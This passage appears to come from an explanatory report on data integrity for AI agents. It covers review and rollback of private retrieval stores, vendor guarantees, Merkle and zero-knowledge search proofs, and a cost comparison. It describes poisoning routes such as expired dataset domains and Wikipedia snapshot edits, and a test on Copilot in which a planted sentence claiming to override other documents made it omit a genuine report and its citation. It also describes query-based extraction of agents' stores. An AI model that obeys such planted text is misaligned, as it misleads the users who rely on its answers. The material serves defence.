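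Automated fact-checkers are also often wrong. Schlichtkrull cites a 2024 competition in which the best systems correctly verified 60–65% of real-world claims. Newer systems are probably better, but even a fairly accurate checker can do harm when most claims are true. Suppose an agent checks 100 claims, of which 10 are false, and the checker correctly judges 65% of both the true and the false claims. It would catch six or seven of the false claims and reject about 31 of the 90 true ones. At 95% accuracy, it would catch nine or ten false claims and reject four or five true ones. An agent loses fewer true claims if it responds to a failed check by searching further instead of deleting the claim.

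The evidence also has to come from a source the attacker hasn't reached. The checking agent in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* had no such source, and Schlichtkrull warns that attackers can also plant false material in the sources a fact-checker uses.

Sometimes the evidence needed to check a source doesn't exist yet. Fake charities were the most successful attacks in Schlichtkrull's test, and without help the models relayed 99.5% of them. People give most in the days after a disaster, when an honest new charity may have no record for an agent to find. Waiting for evidence would stop the fraud but also delay real aid. An agent could instead direct the donation to an established relief organisation, whose record it can check at once.

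## Running a private data store

Filters and fact-checks work on documents that a search has already returned. An organisation that owns the data store can also control what goes into it by deciding who may add or change records, holding new records until someone has checked them, and keeping every earlier version so it can undo changes. Someone who runs an agent on the open web can do none of this, because other people own the pages.

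The owner has to build most of these controls around the search software. *TriShieldRAG* points out that FAISS, a common library for similarity search, does not record who owns a document or who may write one. A company that only loads its files into such a library has a private store with no control over who can write to it.

### One record from entry to correction

Suppose a tax-advice firm runs an agent that answers clients' questions using a store of government documents. In one record, the standard deduction for a single filer (the amount of income exempt from US federal tax) is $15,000.

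When an employee submits a document, the software checks that she has permission to add documents, then saves the text with her name, the date and the source. It also saves a hash, a short code computed from the text. Changing $15,000 to $15,500 in the text would change the hash, so anyone can detect the edit later by recomputing the hash and comparing it with the saved one.

A plain hash gives little protection if it sits next to the record, because an intruder who alters the text can compute a new hash to match. A keyed hash prevents this by mixing in a secret key:

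tag = HMAC(key, text, embedding)

The retriever compares a record's embedding, a list of numbers, with the query, so the tag also reveals attempts to make a record turn up in the wrong searches. The design in *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhou, Feng and Yang, 2025) attaches such a tag to each public entry and triggers a rollback if there is a mismatch. The security proofs assume that the intruder can reach only the stored data and that the keys stay in protected hardware, so they don't cover an employee with permission to edit.

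Before the record becomes searchable, a second employee compares it with the original. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of delay using 600 newsgroup posts, some planted texts and an automated checker with a backlog. With no review, searches aimed at the planted texts returned them 49 times in a typical run. That fell to 34 when new records were searchable while they waited for review, to 7 when any record that hadn't passed within a second was hidden, and to zero when records were reviewed before release.

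Reviewing records before release meant that honest ones took 6.3 seconds to become searchable, instead of 3 milliseconds. Few owners of tax guides would notice the delay, so reviewing first seems the obvious choice for a store like this one. The one-second limit suits live material such as prices, but in every run, all six honest records that the researchers tracked expired before the checker reached them, and they typically disappeared for about five seconds.

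Those counts assume a checker that never makes mistakes. An actual detector caught 125 of 128 planted texts of the kind it was built for, but only 4 of 64 of another kind. It also wrongly rejected 65 of 320 legitimate records. A person comparing a tax figure with the original would probably do better, but would need minutes or hours.

When the deduction rises the next year, the firm adds a new version beside the old one and marks the dates on which each applies, because an agent answering a question about last year's return still needs the old figure. The firm also saves dated snapshots of the whole store. If a client complains in June about an answer from March, the firm can rerun the question on the March snapshot and see what the agent read, whereas a web page might have changed since then.

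Suppose someone notices that the record gives $15,500. The version history shows who changed the record and when. The firm hides the false version, restores the earlier one, and searches the agent's logs for clients who received the wrong figure.

The firm also has to decide how much else to hide. If a thief used an employee's account, everything from that account is suspect. Xu and colleagues tested hiding everything from the affected source, hiding one batch, and hiding only the individual bad records. All three options removed every planted text, but they also removed about 83%, 43% and 0% of the honest records, respectively. The narrowest option works only when the firm knows exactly which records are bad.

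A deleted record can survive in copies. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's own files. Copilot kept using deleted text for about 42 to 183 seconds because it searched stored copies and refreshed them only periodically. Backups last much longer, so a firm that restores last month's backup after a server failure may bring back a false figure it had deleted. Xu and colleagues therefore advise owners to keep a list of revoked records for as long as any old copy exists and to apply it at every restore, though they didn't test that step.

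### Input, processing and storage

The security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguishes several kinds of integrity in *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity*. Three of them correspond to points where the tax record could go wrong.

| Type of integrity | How the tax record could fail | Example of a real failure | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The employee types $15,500 | A mistaken command took Facebook offline in 2021 | Authenticated sources, several independent inputs |
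| Processing | Software reads the figure from the wrong column | A control-room process failed to refresh before the 2003 blackout in the US and Canada | Formally verified algorithms, monitoring |
| Storage | Someone alters the saved text | A corrupted database file halted all departing US flights in 2023 | Cryptographic protection against tampering, distributed copies, backups |

Schneier also lists contextual integrity, which means using data in the way the people it describes expect. The tax firm would violate it if the agent used one client's return to advise another.

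Hashes and version histories mostly protect data after it is stored. If the employee mistypes the figure, a matching hash will show only that the mistyped figure hasn't changed since it was stored. To catch an input or processing error, someone has to compare the record with the original document.

### A data store for each person

In *Building Trustworthy AI Agents* (December 2025), Schneier proposes keeping each person's data in a separate store that the person controls and that different AI systems can read with permission. He argues that assistants work from incomplete and inaccurate information about their users, who have no standard way to correct it. With such a store, users could see and correct the information an assistant has about them. His main argument is that building AI and protecting data require different expertise, so separating them lets each improve without waiting for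 the other.

He sets six requirements. The store should collect data from many sources, supply it to many models, prove that the data is accurate, and let the user grant, revoke and audit access. It should withstand "read attacks", which steal data, and "write attacks", which add or change it. People should be able to use it without security training.

Schneier has a commercial interest in this idea. He works for Inrupt, which sells data stores of this kind, and he discloses in the essay that he is developing an extension of Solid there, a protocol for personal data stores that Tim Berners-Lee designed. The essay contains no tests of the proposal.

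Proof of accuracy is probably the hardest requirement to meet, because the more control users have over the store, the less others can rely on it as evidence. In Schneier's example, an agent negotiates a bank loan, and the bank wants evidence that the applicant's data is complete and accurate. But an applicant with full control of the store could delete the record of a missed payment. A previous lender's signature would prove that a payment record is genuine, but it wouldn't show whether the applicant had removed others.

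### Advice from the security agencies

The main official guidance is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They released it on May 22, 2025. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends it to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others.

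Much of the advice matches the steps in the tax example. Owners should take data from authoritative sources where possible, check it for false material before adding it, and sign the dataset when it enters the store. Whoever changes a record should sign the change and add the new version as a new entry. A signed ledger that allows additions but no deletions should record the history, so that no single person can alter data unnoticed. The NSA and its partners accept that owners may still need to delete old material, which is hard to reconcile with a ledger that allows no deletions.

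The document covers data used to train and to operate AI systems, but most of its detail is about training. For example, it tells developers to verify the database's certificate before each training run, and to stop and audit the database if the check fails. The owner of an agent's data store could do the same before rebuilding the search index.

The agencies' advice on telling ageing data from an attack carries over less well. They suggest that slow changes in a system's accuracy usually come from ageing data and that abrupt ones point to an attack. But altering one tax figure would barely change overall accuracy. One of the agencies' own examples of ageing data, a supplier switching from miles to kilometres, would also be an abrupt change without any attack.

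### Errors copied from the open web

Many private stores contain copies of public pages, including any errors in them. The agencies describe two ways to exploit this. One involves public datasets that are lists of links, some of them to sites whose addresses have expired. Anyone who buys an expired address controls what later users of the list download from it. Buying enough addresses to poison a dataset often costs about $1,000 in total, and in one case only $60.

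The other method exploits the downloadable snapshots that Wikipedia publishes twice a month at known times. An attacker can add false text to an article just before a snapshot, which will then contain the text even if volunteers correct the live article an hour later. A company that loads the snapshot has a permanent copy of the error.

Hashes help against expired addresses if whoever compiled the list recorded the hashes while the pages were genuine, but not against the Wikipedia edit, which was already in the snapshot when anyone first computed a hash. For pages that nobody has curated, the agencies recommend trusting material that appears on many different websites. This makes an attack more expensive, but reports of the nonexistent Google update also appeared on many websites. The agencies also recommend that organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled data not use it until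 some infrastructure for trust exists.

### People and tools that can write to the store

Many people inside the organisation may also be able to write to a private store. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy risks in RAG systems, warns that staff in many organisations may have unrestricted access to all stored documents, and that managing access by hand leads to mistakes. *DenialRAG* (2026) lists company wikis, shared documentation and material imported from other firms as routes by which corrupted text can enter the store.

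RoyChowdhury and colleagues tried such an attack on Copilot, using an invented clothing company. A manager's genuine report showed sales of fleece jackets rising by 25–65% in three regions. A saleswoman shared a fake report that showed sales falling by the same percentages. When an executive asked about sales, Copilot presented both reports with links, so he could see that they conflicted. Copilot left out the genuine report only after the researchers added a sentence to the fake one stating that it overrode all other documents. Another added sentence made Copilot omit the citation as well.

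The saleswoman only needed to be able to share a file of her own, without access to the manager's. But the attack relied on instructions, which injection filters are designed to catch, and Microsoft may have changed Copilot since 2024. The plain fake's failure is only mildly reassuring, because it failed when the search also returned the genuine report, which won't happen if the store has no other record on the subject.

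RoyChowdhury and colleagues also describe how a false answer can outlast its source. The executive saves Copilot's answer in a new document, and the saleswoman deletes her fake document. Later searches return the executive's document, whose author is now someone honest and senior. An owner could reduce this risk by labelling agent-written text, or by keeping it out of the store until someone has traced its sources.

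Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) explain in *MalTool* that a tool installed for an agent typically inherits the agent's access to files. A malicious tool can therefore also add or delete records in the agent's knowledge base. The scanners they tested missed many malicious tools and flagged some harmless ones. A simpler protection is to give the agent and its tools read-only access and send all additions through a separate process.

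An insider with legitimate editing rights is harder to stop. Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, points out that a dishonest employee can sign a false tax figure with a valid key, and it will pass the signature check. Filters that compare embeddings won't catch it either. A passage with a deduction changed from $15,000 to $65,000 had a similarity of 0.9998 out of 1 to the original, because embeddings capture a passage's topic much better than its numbers.

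Patil's software instead extracts each number, works out what it refers to, and compares it with the same number in other documents. It caught all 430 simulated changes to text from the US tax authority, while filters based on embeddings missed 79–90%. The comparison only works if at least one other document gives the figure. The software also flags changes that fall outside the government's usual update schedule. A person would still have to check these, because the software would also flag a genuine change that Congress made partway through a year.

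### A list of approved documents

An owner can also restrict the agent to a list of approved documents. Yingyan He tested this in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (2026), using official guidance to the UK's building regulations, where a wrong stair width could make an escape route unsafe. With five planted passages per question and no defence, the system gave the planted value for 33 of 150 questions. Its wrong answers sounded about as confident as its right ones.

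One defence was a list of approved documents and their hashes. The software withheld passages from any document not on the list. In the main setup, this caused no measurable loss of accuracy on the unaltered store, although a variant lost 32 percentage points. Another defence, which checked each answer against its cited evidence, worked mostly by refusing to answer. Setups that used it refused 69–80% of the questions under attack and lost up to 74 percentage points of accuracy on the unaltered store.

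However, text from documents left off the approved list could still reach the model. He left a genuine amendment off the list to see what the system would lose, and found no measurable loss. The software, LightRAG, builds a network of the things that documents mention and writes a description of each. It had done this before the filter acted, so the amendment's wording still reached the model in 14 of 16 cases. Planted text could reach the model in the same way. He therefore recommends approving documents before the software indexes them.

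Official updates are a weak point even with such a list, because the owner has to accept them. When the researcher He planted fake amendment notices, all 18 answers on the subject repeated them. He advises organisations to authenticate and log every amendment, and to have a person check any value that affects safety.

### Old, narrow or slanted contents

A private store changes only when its owner updates it. If the tax firm misses a new edition, every copy in its store will give the old figure, while a search of the open web might have found the new one. A store can also hold both old and new editions. He's test included two questions about which official document a value came from, and the system never named the document that currently applied. He recommends that answers state the document, the edition and the date it took effect, so that readers can notice an old edition.

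The store also covers less than the web. When it has nothing on a question, the agent has to decline, answer from memory or search the web, and searching the web brings back the risks the owner wanted to avoid. It is unclear how often this happens in practice. RoyChowdhury and colleagues tested a commercial product, but they used an invented company and its documents, and He tested a single experimental store. Neither study measured how many errors a private store prevents in daily use, or how many questions it leaves unanswered.

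The owner's choice of sources can be one-sided as well. Suppose a drug company fills its store with its own trials, all of them accurate and most of them favourable. Every hash will match and every signature will be valid, but the agent will overestimate the drug. The security agencies recommend that training data represent all the relevant information on a topic, and the same standard would suit a data store. Someone other than the person who chose the sources should probably check the store against that standard.

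### Reconstructing a store by asking questions

People who can only question the agent can still copy much of what it reads. In August 2026, Zang, Wang and colleagues, in *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents*, asked 200 questions of agents whose stores held 200 records each. They recovered 74.3% of the records on average when they had rough descriptions of the agent's other tools, and 66.3% when they didn't. Their software took names and details from each answer and used them to ask about records it hadn't yet recovered.

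Ordinary questions reveal much less of a store than the attack does. On a store of medical consultations, 200 questions from a medical exam recovered 41% of the records, while the attack recovered 82%. When the attack was limited to 200 questions, its coverage fell once a store held 700 or more records, so copying a large store would take many more questions.

Telling the agent to refuse such requests reduced recovery from 82% to 58% on the medical store and from 74% to 63% on a legal one. The instruction had limited effect because each question looks like a normal request, and only the sequence reveals the purpose. The attack also worked on agents that the researchers built on three commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPTs.

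Copying a private data store mainly threatens confidentiality, for example if a competitor copies a collection of research reports. It could also help someone who wants to corrupt the store, because they could see from a copy which subjects have only one record, where no other record would contradict a false one.

The attack can't recover records that the user has no permission to see. A company can therefore limit the damage by giving each user access only to the records they need, and by having the database, rather than the model, enforce those limits. Many tools don't make this easy. Zang and colleagues examined 4,626 agent tools and found that 56.2% had no permission settings of their own.

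## What vendors can guarantee

An organisation that doesn't want to maintain a data store can pay a vendor to search one for it. Some vendors offer an integrity guarantee, which may be a promise in a contract, an auditor's report or a mathematical proof. A buyer needs to know what the guarantee covers, because "reliable data" can mean at least four things.

Suppose a vendor sells access to government car recall notices, and a used-car dealer's agent searches them to find out whether a certain hatchback has a known defect. The vendor could make four promises about the result.

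| Promise | How it could fail | What could support it | Who could prevent the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data is unaltered since publication | The agency wrote that the recall covers cars built up to 2022, but the vendor's copy gives 2021 | The agency's digital signature, a hash tree | The vendor |
| The vendor ran the search correctly | The vendor searched last month's copy to save money | An audit, a proof of the search | The vendor |
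| The search left out nothing that matched | Two notices cover the car, and the search returned one | A completeness proof, for some kinds of search | The vendor |
| The content is true | The agency got the build dates wrong | Source ratings, a second independent source | The agency |

A vendor can keep any of the first three promises and still pass on a false notice. The agency that made the mistake usually has no contract with the dealer, so the dealer can't easily recover the loss from it. The dealer's contract with the vendor may not help either, even when the vendor caused the failure.

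### Search results "as is"

Brave, which makes a browser and runs a search engine, sells search results to software developers. Under its *Search API Terms of Use* (2026), Brave provides the results "as is", with no warranty that they are accurate, complete or free of errors, or that it will correct any errors. The terms also say that customers should not use answers written by Brave's own AI to give legal, medical or financial advice.

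Suppose the dealer's agent uses Brave and misses a recall because the search returned an old page. The brakes fail, and the buyer sues both the dealer and Brave. Brave excludes liability for indirect and incidental losses, which may include what the dealer has to pay the buyer. The dealer has also agreed to cover Brave's losses from claims about products built on Brave's search service. Brave promises to defend customers against claims that its software infringes intellectual property, but that promise excludes the search results.

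The dealer might also struggle to show what went wrong, because Brave bars customers from storing search results, apart from the temporary storage their software needs to run. A customer that kept dated snapshots, as a firm can with its own data store, would probably break the contract.

Tavily, which sells web search for AI applications, describes its results more confidently on a help page than in its contract. Tavily (2025) states on the help page that its method of gathering information from authoritative sources "guarantees the information is relevant, accurate, and verifiable". Under its *Terms of Services Agreement*, the company has no obligation to provide "a certain result". Fees are normally non-refundable, and customers must cover Tavily's losses from their use of the service. The help page describes how Tavily chooses its sources but offers no remedy if a result is wrong.

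The same terms bar customers from disclosing any performance analysis of the service to third parties. A customer that measured how often Tavily returned false pages couldn't publish the result, so other buyers would have to repeat the measurement.

Customers who buy a finished agent instead of a search service still have to check its output. The *Enterprise Terms of Service* of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, require customers to acknowledge that they shouldn't rely on factual statements in the output without checking them independently, and to tell their own users the same.

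Such disclaimers are much older than AI agents. Google's *Terms of Service* (1999) already offered its services "AS-IS". A company that indexes the open web can't check what millions of strangers write there, so it can reasonably decline to promise that every page is true. The same disclaimer is harder to justify for failures the company could prevent, such as searching an old copy of its index.

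In their standard terms, Brave expressly refuses to warrant accuracy, and Tavily accepts no duty to provide a particular result. Two companies' terms don't show what the whole market offers. Brave also allows separately signed order forms, so a large customer may be able to negotiate stronger guarantees. A vendor with a small, curated collection, such as official drug labels, could also safely promise more than a company that searches the whole web.

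### What an audit covers

Business customers often ask a software vendor for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the vendor's internal controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes the criteria, which fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, and the vendor chooses which others to include. A Type I report assesses the design of the controls on a particular date, and a Type II report also assesses whether they worked over a period of months.

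Processing integrity is the category closest to the promise that the vendor ran the search correctly. The auditor examines whether the system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised, judged against the vendor's own objectives. For the recall service, the auditor could test whether every notice the vendor downloaded reached the index, and whether a failed download set off an alarm.

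"Accurate" here means that the software processes data correctly, not that the data is true. If the agency publishes a wrong date and the vendor's software copies it correctly, the control has worked. An auditor also tests only a sample of the vendor's operations, so the report can't show that one particular search ran correctly. If the controls fail a month later, the customer's right to compensation still depends on the contract, not on the report.

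Buyers may see only a badge, such as the "SOC2 Type II" shown on one software listing in the online marketplace of AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The listing doesn't show which categories the report covers, so a buyer would have to read the report to find out whether the audit included processing integrity. AWS says that a third party supplies the SOC 2 information and that it is for informational purposes only. In its listing for Brave's search service, AWS also declines to warrant that vendors describe their products accurately.

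### Ratings of sources

None of these documents addresses whether the content is true. Source-rating companies come closer to doing so. *Detox Your AI*, NewsGuard's sales page for AI companies, offers ratings of 35,000 news and information sources. NewsGuard's staff rate the sources by journalistic criteria, and an AI company can use the ratings to keep unreliable sites out of training data and search results.

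NewsGuard also sells a database of known false claims, with examples of how each one appears in text, images, video and audio. Its analysts will test a customer's product with questions about false claims and send alerts about new propaganda campaigns.

A rating covers a whole outlet, not individual statements, and raters are unlikely to have assessed a little-read personal website like the one with the hot-dog ranking. Vendors could treat every unrated site as unreliable, but that would also remove accurate pages on subjects that few other sites cover.

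The database of false claims has a different gap, because analysts can only add claims they have noticed. It should work well against a rumour that has circulated for weeks but poorly against a new one. An AI company that uses the ratings would probably prevent more errors by removing low-rated pages before the model reads them than by labelling them, because simple reliability labels had little effect on models in the Seoul tests.

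### Signatures and hash trees

The promise that data is unaltered is easier to prove because nobody has to judge whether the data is true. The agency can sign each recall notice with a secret key. Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key, but they can't use that key to forge a new one. Some private stores are instead protected by keyed hashes, which anyone able to check can also forge.

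If the vendor changes 2022 to 2021, the signature no longer matches the notice. A dealer that has the agency's genuine public key can detect the change without trusting the vendor. An encrypted connection to the agency's website shows the vendor that a page came from that site, but doesn't give the vendor any proof it can pass on to the dealer.

Signatures don't work well with the way search tools usually return text. A signature covers the exact text the publisher signed, but a search tool may return a snippet, a summary or a page without its footnotes. The publisher would have to sign each passage separately, or the agent would need the whole page. A signature on an outdated notice also stays valid unless the publisher adds an expiry date or a way to look up the latest version. If Reddit signed a discussion thread, the signature would also cover any advertisement planted in it.

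A publisher with many records can protect them all with one signature by using a hash tree, also known as a Merkle tree. Suppose the agency has four notices, r₁ to r₄, in order of date: 3 February, 10 April, 22 June and 5 September. Its software computes a hash of each notice, then combines the hashes in pairs:

h₁ = H(r₁), h₂ = H(r₂), h₃ = H(r₃), h₄ = H(r₄)

h₁₂ = H(h₁ | h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃ | h₄)

root = H(h₁₂ | h₃₄)

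Here H is the hash function and the bar means that the software joins two hashes together. The agency signs only the root.

When the dealer's agent asks for the April notice, the vendor returns r₂ along with h₁, h₃₄ and the signed root. The agent's software computes h₂ from the notice, combines it with h₁ to get h₁₂, and combines that with h₃₄ to get the root. If the result matches the signed root, the notice is the one the agency published, because changing a single digit in r₂ would produce a different root.

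The evidence stays small as the collection grows, because each extra hash doubles the number of records the tree can hold. The four-record tree needs two hashes per notice. A tree of about a million records needs 20, or 640 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each.

### Soundness and completeness

Since the early 2000s, researchers have studied outsourced databases, in which an owner stores data on another company's servers. They call a query result sound if every record in it is genuine and unaltered, and complete if it contains every record the query should return. The hash check on r₂ establishes soundness, but it doesn't show whether the vendor hid another notice.

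Sorting the records by date can provide that evidence. Suppose the agent asks for all notices from April and May, and the vendor returns r₂, its neighbours r₁ and r₃, and the hash h₄. The agent's software rebuilds the root from these, which also confirms that the three notices are adjacent in the tree. Since r₁ is from February and r₃ is from June, the tree can't contain another notice from April or May. If the vendor left out r₂ and claimed that nothing matched, the check would fail because r₁ and r₃ are not adjacent.

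This proof works only if the agency put every notice into the tree in the right order and the query has a definite boundary, such as a range of dates. A search by meaning has no such boundary, because every document resembles the query to some degree and the search returns only the closest few. Proving that those results are complete would require showing that no other document is closer.

Such proofs exist for data with few dimensions, where only a few numbers describe each record. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases* that these proofs work by showing that the skipped parts of the collection can't contain a closer record. They require far too much computation for embeddings of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Large systems therefore use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which examines a small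 part of the collection and usually finds close matches. Recent proofs for vector search show that the vendor followed a stated approximate procedure. This supports the promise of a correct search, but the search may still have missed a closer record.

### Proofs for search by meaning

A vendor could cheat in several ways that a customer can't see in a list of results. *V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, March 2026) includes among them cutting the search short to save money, using an old copy of the data, and moving unfavourable articles about a sponsor down the results. The system it describes lets a customer challenge a result after receiving it.

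Before answering any queries, the vendor publishes a commitment, which is a short code computed from hashes of the whole index. It can't later change the index without changing the commitment. The index groups similar embeddings into clusters and stores each embedding in compressed form, as a series of references to standard pieces. To answer a query, the vendor's software follows five steps:

1. Measure the distance from the query to the centre of every cluster.
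2. Choose the nearest clusters.
3. Calculate the distances from the query to the standard pieces used in those clusters.
4. Add up these distances to estimate how far each record is from the query.
5. Return the records with the lowest totals.

If the customer challenges the result, the vendor produces a zero-knowledge proof that the result is exactly what the five steps produce on the committed index. The proof does not reveal the rest of the index, so a vendor can provide one even for a search of a paid archive.

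Making a proof takes far more computing than the search itself. In Qiu and colleagues' largest comparison, on an index with room for 65,536 records, making one took 24 seconds and 447 gigabytes of memory. A more direct method took almost nine minutes to prove the same search. The faster method's proof was 249 kilobytes and took about a hundredth of a second to check. Customers will probably dispute few results, so vendors can limit the total computing by making proofs only on request.

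Protected hardware that certifies which program it ran could provide similar evidence. But the customer would have to trust the hardware's maker, and the vendor would have to run every search on that hardware in case someone later disputed a result.

*Atlas* (Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues, September 2026) describes a faster system for a more accurate kind of search. Its index links each record to similar ones. A search starts at a fixed record and follows the links towards the query, keeping a shortlist of the best matches so far. The number of steps normally varies by query, but this kind of proof needs a length set in advance, so Atlas stops each search after a fixed number of steps. This reduces accuracy only slightly.

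The table compares the two systems on standard image datasets. The ranges for V3DB run from a setting that needs less computation to a more accurate one. The last column shows how often the search ranked the actual nearest record first.

| Collection | System | Time to make a proof | Nearest record first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million records, 128 numbers each | V3DB | 6.4–29.2 seconds | 45–50% |
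| | Atlas | 0.8 seconds | Over 90% |
| 1 million records, 960 numbers each | V3DB | 13.4–263.9 seconds | 15–19% |
| | Atlas | 36.7 seconds | Over 90% |
| 100 million records, 128 numbers each | Atlas | 2.0 seconds | Over 90% |

The two teams used different computers for these tests. On similar hardware, Avramov and colleagues found that Atlas needed 0.64 seconds to exceed the accuracy that V3DB reached in 29.2 seconds. Its proofs were 16.5 kilobytes for records of 128 numbers and took at most 0.07 seconds to check. For records of 960 numbers, they were 75.5 kilobytes and took 1.9 seconds to check.

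In a question-answering test on text, Avramov and colleagues needed 13.3 seconds per proof in their most accurate setting. Text embeddings often contain many more than 128 numbers, and shortening them to 128 reduced the time to 4.3 seconds but lowered the answers' scores by 3.5 to 6.1 points out of 100. A research agent that waited 13.3 seconds for a proof after each of 40 searches would lose about nine minutes. It could avoid most of the delay by checking proofs while it continued to work, or by checking them only for the searches that its conclusions depend on.

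### When the owner and the search company are different

Some publishers own their data but pay a cloud company to run the searches, as a newspaper might with its archive. In November 2026, Zhou and colleagues described VIDA, a system for this arrangement. The newspaper builds the index and a hash tree, and signs the tree's root. The cloud company runs the search and sends the results with evidence that the reader's software uses to repeat the search.

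The simplest evidence would be every embedding that the search examined. In a test on 999,000 texts, with embeddings of 3,072 numbers each, that came to 77.6 megabytes for one query. VIDA avoids sending the embeddings by using a standard formula for distance:

distance² = ‖x‖² + ‖q‖² − 2⟨x, q⟩

Here x is a record's embedding and q is the query's. ‖x‖ and ‖q‖ are their lengths, and ⟨x, q⟩ is their inner product, found by multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding the results. The newspaper's hash tree already contains ‖x‖ and a short commitment to x, and the reader can calculate ‖q‖, so the cloud company only has to supply the inner products and one combined proof that they are correct. If the repeated search needs a record that the company left out, the check fails.

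On that collection, a version of VIDA that also compresses embeddings took 0.52 seconds to return and verify 400 results. ANNProof, an earlier system that sends full embeddings, took 6.1 seconds, or 1.5 seconds with similar compression. With ten results and a lower accuracy target, compressed VIDA was slower than compressed ANNProof, taking 0.24 seconds instead of 0.12. Agents often ask for only a few results, so VIDA may save them less time than it did in the 400-result test. VIDA's index also took about five and a half times as long to build as ANNProof's.

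VIDA's guarantee depends on the data's owner being honest. That assumption is reasonable when, for example, a reader trusts the newspaper that owns the articles but not the cloud company that searches them. The guarantee doesn't help much when one vendor both assembles the data and runs the search, as is usual for web search services.

### What a valid proof leaves open

V3DB and Atlas guard against a dishonest vendor only after it has committed to an index. The proof will fail if the vendor buries an unfavourable article about a sponsor during a search, but every proof will pass if the vendor deleted the article before making the commitment. Every proof will also pass on a store that contains only the favourable sleep trials. Zero-knowledge proofs may make a deletion harder to notice, because they hide the rest of the collection from outsiders.

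A vendor could also hide a record without deleting it. Avramov and colleagues leave the quality of the index out of their proof, although they note that other techniques could check whether its links connect similar records. Without such a check, a vendor could include an article in the index but give it no incoming links, so that only a search starting at that article would reach it. V3DB's proof doesn't establish that a record's embedding matches its text, so a vendor could file an article about faulty brakes under an embedding for gardening.

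The proof also takes the snapshot as given. Qiu and colleagues rely on other systems, such as a signed public log, to establish which commitment is current. If the dealer's agent accepts last month's commitment, it will receive a valid proof of a search through last month's notices. V3DB does not check the query's embedding either, so it would not detect a mistake in converting the question into numbers.

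Even an honest vendor with a current snapshot can miss the best document. On the collection with 960 numbers per record, the more accurate V3DB setting left the nearest record out of the top 100 results for about 48% of queries. Qiu and colleagues found almost the same rate, 47%, for an ordinary version of the search that can't produce proofs, so the approximate search causes nearly all of these misses. V3DB can still give a valid proof for each incomplete list. Atlas misses the nearest record much less often, but its target of 90% still allows one miss in ten queries. A miss may not matter when many pages contain the same answer, but it matters a great deal when only one recall notice covers the car.

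A failed proof doesn't entitle the customer to compensation either. The dealer might show that the vendor's result doesn't match the promised search, yet have no claim under a contract that provides results "as is". The vendor could also refuse to produce a proof, which Qiu and colleagues acknowledge their system can't prevent. To protect the dealer financially, the contract would have to name the search procedure and the schedule for new snapshots, treat a missing proof as a failed one, and set the amount the vendor pays.

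## Choosing between a private store and a vendor guarantee

A well-run private store returns few false records but has nothing on many subjects. A vendor covers more subjects but usually accepts no liability for errors. Which of them costs less depends mainly on how expensive a wrong answer is, and a rough formula makes the trade-off easier to see:

Yearly cost = F + N(r·a·L + u·M) − R

F is the fixed yearly cost, such as staff or a subscription, and N is the number of queries. The term r·a·L is the cost of false returns, where r is the share of queries for which a tool returns false content, a is the adoption rate, and L is the loss from each wrong answer. The term u·M is the cost of gaps, where u is the share of queries with no answer or an outdated one, and M is the loss from each gap. R is any compensation the vendor pays.

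### A worked comparison

All the inputs in this example are invented. Suppose a firm's agent handles 10,000 queries a year and adopts half of the false content it receives, about the rate Yang and colleagues found for four of the stronger models. Each gap costs $20, perhaps because an employee has to look up the answer, and nobody pays compensation.

| | Open web | Private store | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
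| Fixed cost (F) | $0 | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| False returns (r) | 1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Gaps (u) | 1% | 15% | 2% |
| Yearly cost if a wrong answer costs $1,000 | $52,000 | $95,000 | $44,000 |
| Yearly cost if a wrong answer costs $10,000 | $502,000 | $140,000 | $224,000 |

With the vendor, the agent receives false content 40 times a year and adopts it 20 times. At $1,000 each, those wrong answers cost $20,000. Adding $4,000 for the 200 gaps and $20,000 for the subscription brings the total to $44,000.

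The vendor is cheapest when a wrong answer costs $1,000, and the private store is cheapest at $10,000. They cost the same when

L = [ (difference in F)/N + (difference in u)·M ] / [ (difference in r)·a ] = (4 + 2.6) / 0.0015 = $4,400

Below about $730 per wrong answer, the open web is cheaper than either.

The $4,400 threshold depends on the other inputs. With 100,000 queries a year, it would fall to $2,000 because the store's fixed cost would be spread over more queries. If the agent adopted only a quarter of the false content, the threshold would rise to $8,800, so the case for a private store is weaker with models that adopt less false content. If each gap cost $200, the threshold would rise to $20,000.

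The formula also makes private stores look better than they are, because it gives an outdated answer the same cost as no answer. A client who files a return with last year's tax figure may lose far more than $20. Suppose 0.3% of queries to the private store returned an outdated record, the agent adopted half of them, and each did as much damage as any other false answer. If the vendor kept its records current, the private store would then cause as many wrong answers as the vendor and would never be cheaper. Building a store is a poor way to save money for a firm that can't keep its records up to date.

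### What searches cost

Search itself is cheap. Microsoft's *Grounding with Bing*, a service that lets agents search the web, costs $14 per 1,000 searches, or $140 for the firm's 10,000 queries. Keenable's *Serper sells Google SERPs at $1 per 1,000* (2026) compared eleven providers in September and listed prices per 1,000 searches of $1 for resold Google results and $5 to $7.50 for services built for AI. The services built for AI include Brave and Tavily, whose standard terms don't promise accurate results.

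The hypothetical vendor fee of $20,000 is therefore at least 140 times the price of the searches. The rest of the fee would have to cover checked records, a contract that provides compensation, and the work of connecting the agent. Specialist data can cost that much. CNNMoney (2013) reported that Bloomberg's financial data terminals rented for $20,000 a year.

### Quality that buyers can't see

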